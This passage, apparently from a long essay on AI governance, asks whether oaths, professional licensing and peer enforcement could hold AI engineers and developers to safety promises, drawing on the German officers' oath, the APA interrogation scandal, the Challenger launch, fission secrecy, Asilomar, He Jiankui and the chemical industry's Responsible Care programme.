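This combination also makes the oath's own effect hard to measure. If bankers behaved better after swearing it, the reason could be the promise, fear of discipline or other changes in how banks were run. A fair test would need to vary one of these at a time. For example, researchers could remind some bankers of the oath just before a decision, but not others, to see whether its words still affect behavior when everyone faces the same discipline.

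### Proposals for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Sharma proposes a similar combination for AI, modeled on medicine. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and to get one they would have to complete standardized training and show that they were competent. They would then have to follow technical and ethical standards, and could lose their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard of care.

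Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Within months, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict how the disease would spread, and they built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and judged almost none fit for use with patients, though some hospitals were already using them. Under Sharma's scheme, such errors in a life-or-death product would be malpractice, which she thinks would make engineers hesitate to sell shoddy tools to hospitals.

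The threat of losing a licence can deter an engineer from misconduct even if she is unlikely to be caught. Suppose she would receive a $50,000 bonus for signing off on an unfinished test, and losing her licence would cost her $2 million in future earnings. If there is a 5% chance that she loses it, the expected cost is $100,000, twice the bonus. A company might gain far more than that from an early launch, but it would need engineers willing to sign.

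OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, a public draft hosted by the University of Oxford's theology faculty, asks people who work on AI to make a personal commitment in front of witnesses, either in the presence of God or in the light of truth and their conscience. Those who take the oath promise to approach their work with humility, make it governable, build with restraint and describe it honestly. The text does not provide for anyone to hear complaints or impose penalties.

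The MBA Oath is an older model for this kind of oath. Business students at Harvard created it after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and the 2008 financial crisis, partly because they were concerned that managers did not police themselves. Like the *Oxford Oath*, it was inspired by the Hippocratic oath, but doctors also need a licence to practise.

### Objections

An oath for AI engineers is weak because they have no licence to lose. Unlike a doctor struck off by a medical board, an engineer dismissed by one developer can go to work for a competitor. Sharma proposes creating a licence, but a legislature would have to require it and be willing to act against companies that object. The engineers' duties would then no longer depend on a voluntary pledge.

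Even a licensing law might not cover the person who decides to release a product, since a chief executive who orders a launch before the tests are finished need not be an engineer. Sharma wants to shift control over design from companies to engineers, who could refuse to build an unsafe product because building it would put their licences at risk. This would work best if the standards also required a licensed engineer to approve each release. Otherwise, the company could exclude engineers who object from the decision.

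Another objection is that the duties are too vague. Two engineers could both swear to build with restraint and then disagree about whether releasing a model after two weeks of testing is restrained. OCTAI's open letter describes AI work as judgement under uncertainty, with limited information and limited power to change things. That reasonably justifies broad language in a statement of ideals, but with such language an accused engineer could nearly always argue that she had kept her oath.

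The experiments also support narrower promises. Isabel Thielmann, who worked on the comparison of honesty oaths, told the Max Planck Society in *Oath against tax evasion* that an oath should be as specific as possible. Her example was a declaration about the income in one's tax return, rather than a general acceptance of ethical principles. An AI engineer's equivalent might be a promise not to approve a release until the outside testers named in the company's safety framework have reported.

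The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that AI engineering is ready for a professional standard of care, because the field is young and its members do not agree on what good practice is. Sharma replies that this is why the field needs professional institutions, which would push engineers to develop shared standards. That seems plausible for medical tools, where researchers already know how to test a prediction against patients' outcomes. Standards would be harder to develop for the most capable models, since a panel might have to judge whether an engineer tested adequately for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. Until the standards exist, the panel would have to either excuse most conduct or punish people under rules they could not have known.

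Finally, insiders could capture the profession. Members who decide who may practise can keep out competitors or punish critics, as the diamond dealers did with Rapaport. Sharma treats professional protectionism as a risk her scheme has to counter. She also points out that technology companies can capture government regulators, who lack the expertise to control design in detail. So the choice may be between two bodies that companies could influence. A licensing panel would be safer if people outside the industry held some of the seats and engineers could appeal to a court.

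### From a game to a company

Participants in these experiments had very little to gain by cheating. At the average income of 49 pence, a participant in the tax game could gain about 17 pence by reporting no income. An executive in a close race might gain billions of dollars by breaking a safety pledge. She might also believe that breaking it is right because a less careful rival would otherwise win, a justification that participants did not have for cheating the Red Cross.

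Participants also swore their oath minutes before they could cheat, while an engineer might swear one at the start of her career and face a serious test ten years later. Zickfeld and colleagues say it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Field studies of oaths and pledges against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have found mixed results or no effect. Young (2025) points out in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that British taxpayers who file their own returns tick a box declaring the information honest, yet evasion costs the government an estimated £5 billion a year.

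Almost everyone in the laboratory agreed to the oath, including people who went on to cheat. If an oath for AI engineers is voluntary, the careful ones may be most likely to take it, so their good conduct would be weak evidence that the oath had changed their behavior. The decision to break a company's promise may also involve dozens of people. Even if an oath persuades most of them to object, a determined executive can overrule them or find someone else to do the work.

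An oath might still help peers to enforce a promise. If an engineer has sworn not to approve an untested release, her colleagues can hold her to it, and she can refuse an order without seeming difficult. We can learn little about this from the main experiments, because the participants had no colleagues who could respond to what they did. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that oaths about trust and character may have failed for this reason, and might work better for decisions made in public.

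The closest evidence comes from *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, in which Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked all the players in a group game to sign a truth-telling oath before exchanging messages about their plans. Coordination rose by nearly 50%, partly because the messages were more truthful and partly because players believed them more. This could matter to developers who would delay a release if they trusted their rivals to do the same. Players in a coordination game do best by matching one another, however, so trust solves most of their problem. In a race, a developer whose rivals trust it to wait can gain by launching first.

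## What happened to professional loyalty under strain?

Outside the laboratory, professionals have colleagues watching them and careers to lose, and their duties can conflict. An officer must obey his commander but also has duties to his country. An engineer works for a company but is supposed to protect the people who depend on its products. Colleagues can penalise a professional for putting one duty above the other, as they did among German army officers, American psychologists and the engineers who built the space shuttle's rockets.

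### The German officers' oath to Hitler

Under the Weimar Republic, German soldiers swore loyalty to the constitution and the country's lawful institutions. After Hitler became chancellor in 1933, they swore loyalty to their people and fatherland instead. President Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, and Hitler took over his office. From that day, soldiers swore by God to give "unconditional obedience" to Hitler personally, with no exception for unlawful orders, and to risk their lives for the oath at any time.

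Werner von Blomberg, the minister responsible for the armed forces, and his aide Walter von Reichenau devised this oath, although people often assume that Hitler did. The two generals hoped that a personal bond would tie Hitler more closely to the army. Blomberg admitted years later that he had not thought through what the oath would mean. The idea would have been familiar to older officers. *Die Wehrmacht im Dritten Reich* (Graml 1997) describes how officers before 1918 had felt bound to Germany's monarchs by a special and very personal loyalty.

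An officer who concluded that Hitler was ruining Germany or ordering crimes had to choose between his oath and his other duties. Refusing to swear was risky. Thousands of officers reportedly claimed to be ill to avoid the ceremony, but had to take the oath when they returned to duty. The theologian Karl Barth lost his professorship for refusing. During the war, the regime executed several men who would not swear, including the Austrian conscientious objector Franz Jägerstätter. Officers had good reason to be afraid, so their obedience is poor evidence that they felt bound by the oath.

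The oath of loyalty to Hitler gave officers an honourable reason to stay out of plots against him, since joining one meant breaking their word. Many also cited the oath in their defence against war crimes charges at the Nuremberg trials, but the judges did not accept it. Defendants had a motive to exaggerate how strongly the oath had bound them, but they presumably chose an excuse they expected others to respect.

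On 20 July 1944, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Hitler survived and the coup failed. Other officers began punishing the conspirators within hours. Colonel General Friedrich Fromm had soldiers shoot Stauffenberg and three others that night in the courtyard of the Army High Command, according to the Plötzensee Memorial Center's *July 20, 1944*.

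On 2 August, ten years to the day after the new oath came in, Hitler ordered the creation of a "court of honour" to identify and expel army officers involved in the plot. Its members were all senior officers, among them Field Marshals Wilhelm Keitel and Gerd von Rundstedt and General Heinz Guderian. They relied on the Gestapo's evidence and heard neither the accused nor any defence. By 14 September, the army had expelled 55 officers and dismissed another 29 on the court's recommendation.

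Besides disgracing a serving officer, expulsion from the army took away his right to a trial before a military court, so the regime could send him to the People's Court, which held show trials. On 8 August, that court sentenced eight of the expelled men to death, and the regime hanged them the same day. A German newspaper report of the time, *Vom Volke gerichtet!* ("Judged by the people!"), called them traitors whom the army had cast out, so their fellow officers' verdict also served as propaganda. German History in Documents and Images' *People's Court President Roland Freisler Presides over the Trial of the Participants* puts the toll of the regime's revenge at about 1,500 arrests and 200 deaths.

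Hitler created the court of honour, picked its members and kept the final decision for himself, so it is not a clear example of a peer sanction, even though officers excluded other officers for disloyalty. Von Groote (1964), in *Bundeswehr und 20. Juli*, claims that Rundstedt and Guderian saw their task as saving whichever of the accused they could. He adds that only civilians and people born later imagined a front dividing the conspirators from other officers. The 29 dismissals might reflect some leniency or weaker evidence. Either way, the generals took part in a purge, and their rank made it look like a judgment by equals. If some of them privately sympathised with the accused, they resembled the landlords who misjudged one another's views on unmarried couples, except that a general who said so might have been killed.

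### The psychologists and military interrogation

Psychologists also say they have a duty to do no harm, which can conflict with orders. The American Psychological Association (APA) has an ethics code and a committee that hears complaints against members. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military assigned psychologists and other specialists to advise on interrogations at its detention camp in Guantanamo Bay. Their advice included limiting uncooperative detainees to four hours of sleep a day. Once journalists began reporting on abuse, the APA had to say what its members could do there.

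A 2002 revision of the American Psychological Association's ethics code already let psychologists follow a law or a superior's order that conflicted with their ethical duties if they could not resolve the conflict. Critics called this the "Nuremberg defense", after the German officers who argued at their trials that they had been following orders.

The American Psychological Association (APA) appointed a task force in 2005, which agreed on 12 ethical guidelines in three days of meetings that June. The board adopted them less than a week later under an emergency procedure. Nearly ten years later, the APA hired a law firm to find out how this had happened. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, examined a large archive of emails and interviewed 148 people. They concluded that APA officials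 had colluded with Defense Department officials to produce guidelines no more restrictive than the military's own rules.

Hoffman and colleagues found that APA officials had several motives. They wanted the favour of the Defense Department, which had done a great deal for psychology as a profession and was deciding how far psychologists could remain involved in intelligence work. They also wanted better press coverage and more room for the profession to grow. One senior APA executive who helped to shape the task force and its guidelines was married to a leading military psychologist who supported the interrogations at Guantanamo.

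The guidelines prohibited any involvement in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but APA officials knew that the Bush administration defined torture very narrowly and described its treatment of detainees as humane. Some of the task force's civilian members wanted definitions based on the Geneva Conventions, but the military members and APA officials rejected them. An earlier draft would also have barred psychologists from techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, although with a large loophole. A Defense Department official on the task force replaced that passage, by hand, with wording that contained no such ban. In the rough sum for deterrence, vague guidelines reduce *q*, the chance that people agree somebody has broken them.

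According to Hoffman and colleagues, the APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, led this effort with Morgan Banks, a senior army psychologist who sat on the task force. Over the next three years, Behnke regularly cleared the APA's positions and public statements with a senior military psychologist. During that time, APA officials secretly worked with the Defense Department to defeat resolutions in the APA's Council of Representatives that would have barred psychologists from interrogations at Guantanamo.

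Hoffman and colleagues found that the APA, which was responsible for punishing misconduct, had improperly handled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists in an attempt to spare them from censure. Dissenters had a difficult time, though nobody seems to have needed to punish them severely. Jean Maria Arrigo, a civilian member of the task force, described how military psychologists dominated it. According to *Torture, Impunity and the American Psychological Association* (2015), an opinion column in Common Dreams, someone told her not to take notes and misled her into expecting later meetings to address her concerns about torture. She took notes anyway and used them to start an archive, which the investigators later consulted.

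Ordinary members disagreed with their officials. The Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *Key Documents* records that 59% of voters in a September 2008 referendum supported new prohibitions on working in places that held detainees. The APA admitted what its officials had done only seven years later, after an outside investigation. Susan McDaniel, who sat on the committee that oversaw it, accepted the investigation's finding of collusion in a statement carried by Social Science Space's *International Debate* (2015). Behnke left his post, the chief executive retired, and Nadine Kaslow, a former APA president, told Psychiatric News that she was sorry the APA had not listened to its critics. The council then voted to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. In January 2016, the Defense Department asked the APA to reconsider, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman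 Report*, a collection of documents from the APA's division for military psychologists.

Some of the people the investigators named reject this history. Banks suggested that the report read too much like a prosecutor's argument to a grand jury. He and two other retired military psychologists sued Hoffman, his firm and the APA for defamation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023). A trial judge dismissed the case under a local law against lawsuits that use the cost of litigation to silence critics. The psychologists appealed, arguing that the city council had no power to pass it. Three judges agreed in 2023, but the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the law in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025). That ruling concerned the council's powers and does not show that the report was accurate.

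The investigators could not compel anyone to talk, and a few important witnesses refused interviews. They found no evidence that APA officials knew about a programme of "enhanced" interrogation, but they concluded that the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out. They also concluded that the drafters of the 2002 revision of the code had made the important changes before September 2001 and not to help interrogators. The findings in the APA's favour make the report more credible, because investigators who wanted to convict it on every count would have had no reason to include them. The emails are also strong evidence of the collusion.

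The dispute over motives is harder to settle. The task force presented psychologists as safety monitors whose presence could keep an interrogation from turning abusive. A psychologist who believed this could see a ban as abandoning the detainees. That argument can justify staying in almost any harmful programme, so a profession that accepts it needs evidence that the monitors stop abuse, and the APA officials chose not to look for any.

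### The engineers and the Challenger launch

The promise in the Challenger case was mostly implicit. Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets, and before each launch NASA asked the company whether the boosters were ready to fly. Thiokol's engineers owed an honest answer to their employer, to NASA and above all to the seven astronauts.

They had known about a weakness in the boosters for years. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint were supposed to keep the burning gas in. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas had burned past the inner ring. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so a cold launch made a leak more likely. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned in a memo six months before the accident that the problem could cost lives.

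On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected overnight temperatures of 18 to 26 degrees Fahrenheit at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees, and the company's executives at first agreed. The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* reconstructs how the executives changed their minds during a conference call with NASA.

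The pressure on Thiokol came from its customer, NASA, which had already put up with five delays. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters caused a delay, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. NASA's officials also reasonably questioned whether cold was the problem, because gas had leaked past a ring on a launch at 75 degrees. The engineers replied that the damage was much worse in the cold. But the officials wanted proof that the rings would fail, and Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol managers on the call, says the engineers could show only that the risk was much higher.

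Thiokol's executives then put NASA on hold. Three of them quickly decided in favour of launching, but the fourth, Robert Lund, who was in charge of engineering, hesitated. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund voted with the others. When the call resumed, nobody told NASA that the engineers still objected. Russell still regrets staying silent. NASA's booster managers told the launch team that the boosters were ready, and the four top officials responsible for the launch later testified that they had never heard about the objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing everyone on board.

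The managers could overrule the engineers that night without punishing anybody, and the punishment began only after the accident, when some of the engineers told a presidential commission what had happened. Thiokol's lawyers had advised them to answer only yes or no. But Allan McDonald, the engineers' supervisor, interrupted a closed hearing to say that the company had recommended against the launch, and Boisjoly gave the commission his memos.

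In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly describes what followed. Ed Garrison, who ran Thiokol's aerospace operations, ordered that Boisjoly be kept away from NASA, while other managers told him how important he was to the redesign of the joints. Garrison also rebuked him for exposing the company's problems in public. Some colleagues blamed the testimony for damaging the company, and some people who had kept quiet were promoted. In July 1986, Boisjoly went on sick leave and did not return.

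Garrison gave the commission a different account from Boisjoly's, saying that Thiokol had changed many people's duties but demoted nobody. Even McDonald says, in the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*, that the company did not demote him but took away his staff and gave him more menial work. Both sides agree that the company moved the engineers but disagree about why. The evidence for shunning by colleagues is weaker. The Independent's *Engineer's seven years of misery for telling truth* describes it, but that article reports a talk by Boisjoly. An obituary quoted by Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* also describes it, but may rest on what he said too.

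Not all of Boisjoly's peers turned against him. Another engineer, Bob Ebeling, spoke up for him in front of Garrison, who told Ebeling to stop. In 1988, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Boisjoly its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. By then he was living on disability payments of 60% of his former salary. He later said he had needed seven years to recover.

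People with power over the company's income helped the engineers more than professional praise could. William Rogers, who chaired the commission, called the suggestion of retaliation shocking and said the two men deserved promotion. Members of Congress threatened to cut Thiokol off from NASA contracts if it punished them. Those contracts were worth many times the $10 million that a delay would have cost. The company gave in, and McDonald, by his own later account, took charge of a successful redesign of the joints. Boisjoly disputed that account, writing that McDonald had only got his old job back and that the redesign was being directed by people who would not admit the original joint's flaws.

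### Which loyalty do peers enforce?

In each case, peer pressure served what the immediate group valued most. The German generals enforced obedience to one man, the APA's officials protected the profession's relationship with the military, and people at Thiokol defended their employer. Each group could describe its conduct as loyalty, and each penalized or sidelined people who put a wider duty first. Peer pressure can therefore be strong and still undermine the promise that outsiders care about. New York's diamond dealers likewise had powers that kept their trade honest, and they used the same powers against Rapaport.

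The most serious penalties came from above. Hitler set up the court of honour, Garrison gave the order to isolate Boisjoly, and the APA's own officials handled its ethics complaints. Much of this was internal sanction, to which colleagues mostly contributed by cooperating, staying silent or resenting the people who had spoken. Their cooperation and silence still mattered. Hitler needed generals to sit on his court, and if a few more people had spoken up on the conference call, the engineers' objection might have reached the launch team.

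Colleagues also have an advantage over the wider profession, because they see dissent immediately. Suppose an engineer who objects to a launch expects her colleagues to impose a cost *a* on her. If she keeps quiet, outsiders may find out with probability *u* and impose a cost *s*. For someone who cares only about these penalties, objecting is worthwhile when

*u* × *s* > *a*.

If an engineer rates her colleagues' resentment at 5 and public disgrace for staying silent at 50, the risk of disgrace outweighs the resentment only when the chance of exposure is above 10%. The shuttle had flown about two dozen missions without a disaster, so an engineer who judged by that record might have put the chance lower, and the threat of disgrace would then have been too weak to outweigh the resentment. Boisjoly objected anyway, which suggests that conscience or fear for the astronauts mattered more to him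 than either penalty.

He also tried to punish the engineers who had said nothing on the call, writing that they lacked conviction or courage and that their later opinions did not matter. This was a metanorm of the kind Axelrod simulated, but it had little force at Thiokol, where the managers who controlled promotions were rewarding some of the silent engineers.

A wider circle of peers judged differently. A majority of the psychologists who voted in the referendum rejected their officials' position, and the scientists who honoured Boisjoly did not depend on Thiokol for their jobs. At an AI developer, an engineer's closest colleagues may own shares in the company and work to the same launch date, so they have a reason to resent her if she reports an unfinished safety test. Researchers elsewhere have less to lose, so enforcing the developer's pledges may depend on whether they hear about the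 unfinished test before the release. The psychologists voted three years after the guidelines, and Boisjoly received his award two years after the accident. Factions within a company can also complicate enforcement, because each may demand loyalty to something different.

The wording of a promise affects how peers can use it. The officers had sworn obedience to a man, so their oath gave them no standard by which to judge him. The APA's guidelines set a standard, but it was vague enough to fit whatever the military was already doing. Thiokol's engineers had a precise standard of no launch below 53 degrees. Their managers overruled it within hours, so its precision did not protect the astronauts, but it did help the investigation afterwards. McDonald could tell the commission exactly what the company had put in writing, and NASA's officials could no longer claim that everyone had been satisfied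 with the temperature. An AI developer's safety framework that names a test and a date could help investigators in the same way, even if it does not stop an executive from launching a model early.

### Are famous cases a biased sample?

These cases are famous because something went wrong. If NASA had accepted Thiokol's first recommendation, the launch would have been delayed again, and few people outside the company would know Boisjoly's name. Engineers may often win such arguments with their colleagues' support without anyone writing about it.

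Studying only disasters could greatly overstate how often colleagues oppose an engineer who objects to a launch. Suppose colleagues support the engineer in 900 of 1,000 such disputes and oppose her in the other 100. One disaster follows from the first group and ten from the second, because managers ignore more warnings when colleagues oppose the engineer. A historian who studied only the eleven disasters would find that colleagues had opposed the engineer in ten of them, or 91%, when the true figure for all disputes was 10%.

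Selection can also hide cases in which peers enforced the wrong loyalty. If colleagues frighten an engineer into silence and the launch succeeds, no commission asks what she thought. Arrigo's notes and the APA's old emails survived partly by luck, and without them the psychologists' case would be much harder to reconstruct. So famous cases might overstate or understate how often peers enforce the wrong loyalty. To measure the rate, researchers would need something like a complete list of launch reviews in which somebody objected, and would then have to find out how colleagues treated each objector, whether or not the launch succeeded.

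Three cases can still show that professional peers can fail to protect the public, as the generals, the ethics office and the promotions at Thiokol illustrate. Comparisons within a case are also less exposed to this bias, because fame does not explain why people in the same episode behaved differently. The APA's officials and its voting members belonged to one profession but disagreed about the same guidelines, and only the officials had a relationship with the Defense Department to protect. McDonald and Boisjoly worked for the same company and told the same commission about the same call. Thiokol sidelined both men when the decision was its own, and it restored McDonald when Congress threatened its contracts.

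## When have rival laboratories and firms held one another to a promise?

Thiokol backed down because Congress could cut off its contracts. Rival laboratories and companies often have nobody above them with that kind of power, and a group that keeps a burdensome promise while others break it may lose out to them. Physicists and biologists faced this problem when their research began to look dangerous, as did chemical companies and nuclear operators after major accidents.

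### Keeping nuclear fission secret

Early in 1939, physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits its nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split other atoms, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used private papers and interviews to piece together what followed.

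Szilard had no job and little standing. When he suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons too. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling him that nobody should publish if the neutrons were found. Weart describes a vaguer letter, in which Szilard wrote that some steps might perhaps be necessary and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on them. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was studying fission as well, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its discovery of the neutrons.

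By then the Columbia physicists had found them too. Szilard and Edward Teller talked a reluctant Fermi into delaying their papers, and on 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more practical scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so the submission date would protect their claim to a discovery, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a competing laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

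Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and, like Fermi and Bohr, thought a bomb was many years away at best. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and then the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected copies to leak to Germany in any case. The secret also seemed to be out already, because an American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had made the French team's discovery before them.

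Szilard argued that the Americans should keep withholding their results even without the French, because they could read Joliot-Curie's results while he could not see theirs, and he would eventually have to join them. Nobody tested this, because Columbia stopped withholding its results once the French had refused. That April, the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

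Physicists in the United States adopted secrecy a year later. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, a second material for bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. He asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His committee would release the harmless ones, circulate the rest to a few researchers, and eventually have those published with their original dates and a note praising the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. The government took no part, and an admiral had told Szilard that the scientists could censor themselves if they felt it necessary.

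A physicist who wanted to publish in a journal now needed the committee's approval, so Breit did not have to persuade each laboratory to trust the others. The French had also stopped competing to publish when war broke out in September 1939. Germany was defeating France as Breit wrote his letters, and this changed minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

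Some of the most valuable secrecy came from individual requests. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, also asked him. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. Szilard also saw that silence hurt young physicists most, since they had no reputation yet, and he proposed paying them extra to compensate.

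### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists made a similar promise in 1974. They had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and some worried that bacteria carrying the new combinations might spread disease. One of them, Robert Pollack, had telephoned the biochemist Paul Berg in 1971 to object to his plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Berg postponed the experiment.

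In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but biologists appear to have complied. It covered few experiments. Several signatories ran laboratories that could have done them first, so they were giving something up themselves. They also promised a conference within months, which made the delay short.

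About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The agreement was not unanimous. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if someone were hurt, which seems to have focused their attention.

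The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, though many said they would.

In 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by putting recombinant DNA into their bone marrow cells without approval from his university's review committee. The NIH found that he had broken its rules, and he lost grants and gave up a senior post at the university. Other scientists also criticised him, but the NIH could take away the money he needed for research. The pause before Asilomar lasted only seven months, so it shows that researchers will wait for one another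 briefly, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have waited for years without the NIH.

### The edited babies

In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. An international summit of scientists had declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to do this before the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. The summit set up no way to check whether scientists complied.

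Several scientists in the United States knew of his plans beforehand, and some tried to talk him out of them. Emails that journalists later obtained show that a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies learned of the pregnancy months before the birth, objected, and stayed on as an adviser. None of the scientists spoke out publicly. They may have felt bound by confidentiality or thought they had persuaded him, and it was not obvious whom they should tell. Second-order free riding may also have contributed, since each could hope that someone else would report him.

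More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning He Jiankui's experiment within about a day of the news that he had created gene-edited twins. The organisers of a second summit on human genome editing, where he was due to speak, called the experiment irresponsible. By then it was easy to speak up, and too late to protect the twins. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and gave two collaborators lesser sentences.

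It is hard to say how far the condemnation alone would have deterred others. In June 2019, before the sentence, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, despite criticism from around the world. Russia's health ministry called his plan premature. He later said he would wait for official approval, so the need for a permit apparently held him back.

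### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Companies can do more than scientists to organise enforcement, because their trade associations have staff and budgets and can expel members. The American chemical industry had good reason to try after 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

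The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care in 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The code on pollution required a company to keep reducing its waste but let it choose by how much. Companies graded their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

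King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether informal pressure was enough. American law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, and they collected ten years of reports from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. About 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity, compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry, and averaged the results for each firm.

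Firms that joined tended to be large and well known. They were dirtier than others in their branch, and they then cleaned up more slowly than firms outside the programme. The difference in pace was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but none of their tests showed that it helped. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise progress while falling behind its competitors.

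The comparison has limits. If members reported their releases more carefully than other firms, they would have looked dirtier than they were. The codes also covered more than emissions. King and Lenox think the most likely problem was opportunism. A careless firm could join, and outsiders could not easily tell it from a careful one.

Another study suggests that the programme did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after a major crisis, an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others more than before, and that this harm shrank once the industry had set up the programme. That protection would have been a fair reward if members had become cleaner, but if they hadn't, the programme was weakening the pressure that had led companies to create it.

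Later studies of its first decade found mixed results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more toxic pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. Yet in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership reduced accidents. Their main estimate is 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69.3%, but another method put the reduction at only 0.66, so its size is very uncertain. Membership could plausibly affect accidents and pollution differently. Managers have reasons to use good advice on preventing explosions, which wreck the company's own plant and make the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people.

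Critics had long said the programme needed outside inspectors, and the association agreed to bring them in. According to Quality Digest, most members believed certification would improve performance, although nobody looked forward to another audit. Certification became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

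Neither result rules out a small benefit. King had been more hopeful in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he cited a government report that said his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise. One likely reason for the disappointing results is that auditors checked whether a company's management system met the programme's specification, and a company can document its procedures without reducing its toxic emissions.

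### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors concluded that one more accident anywhere could put them all out of business, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Rees, takes its title from this predicament. Membership in INPO is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

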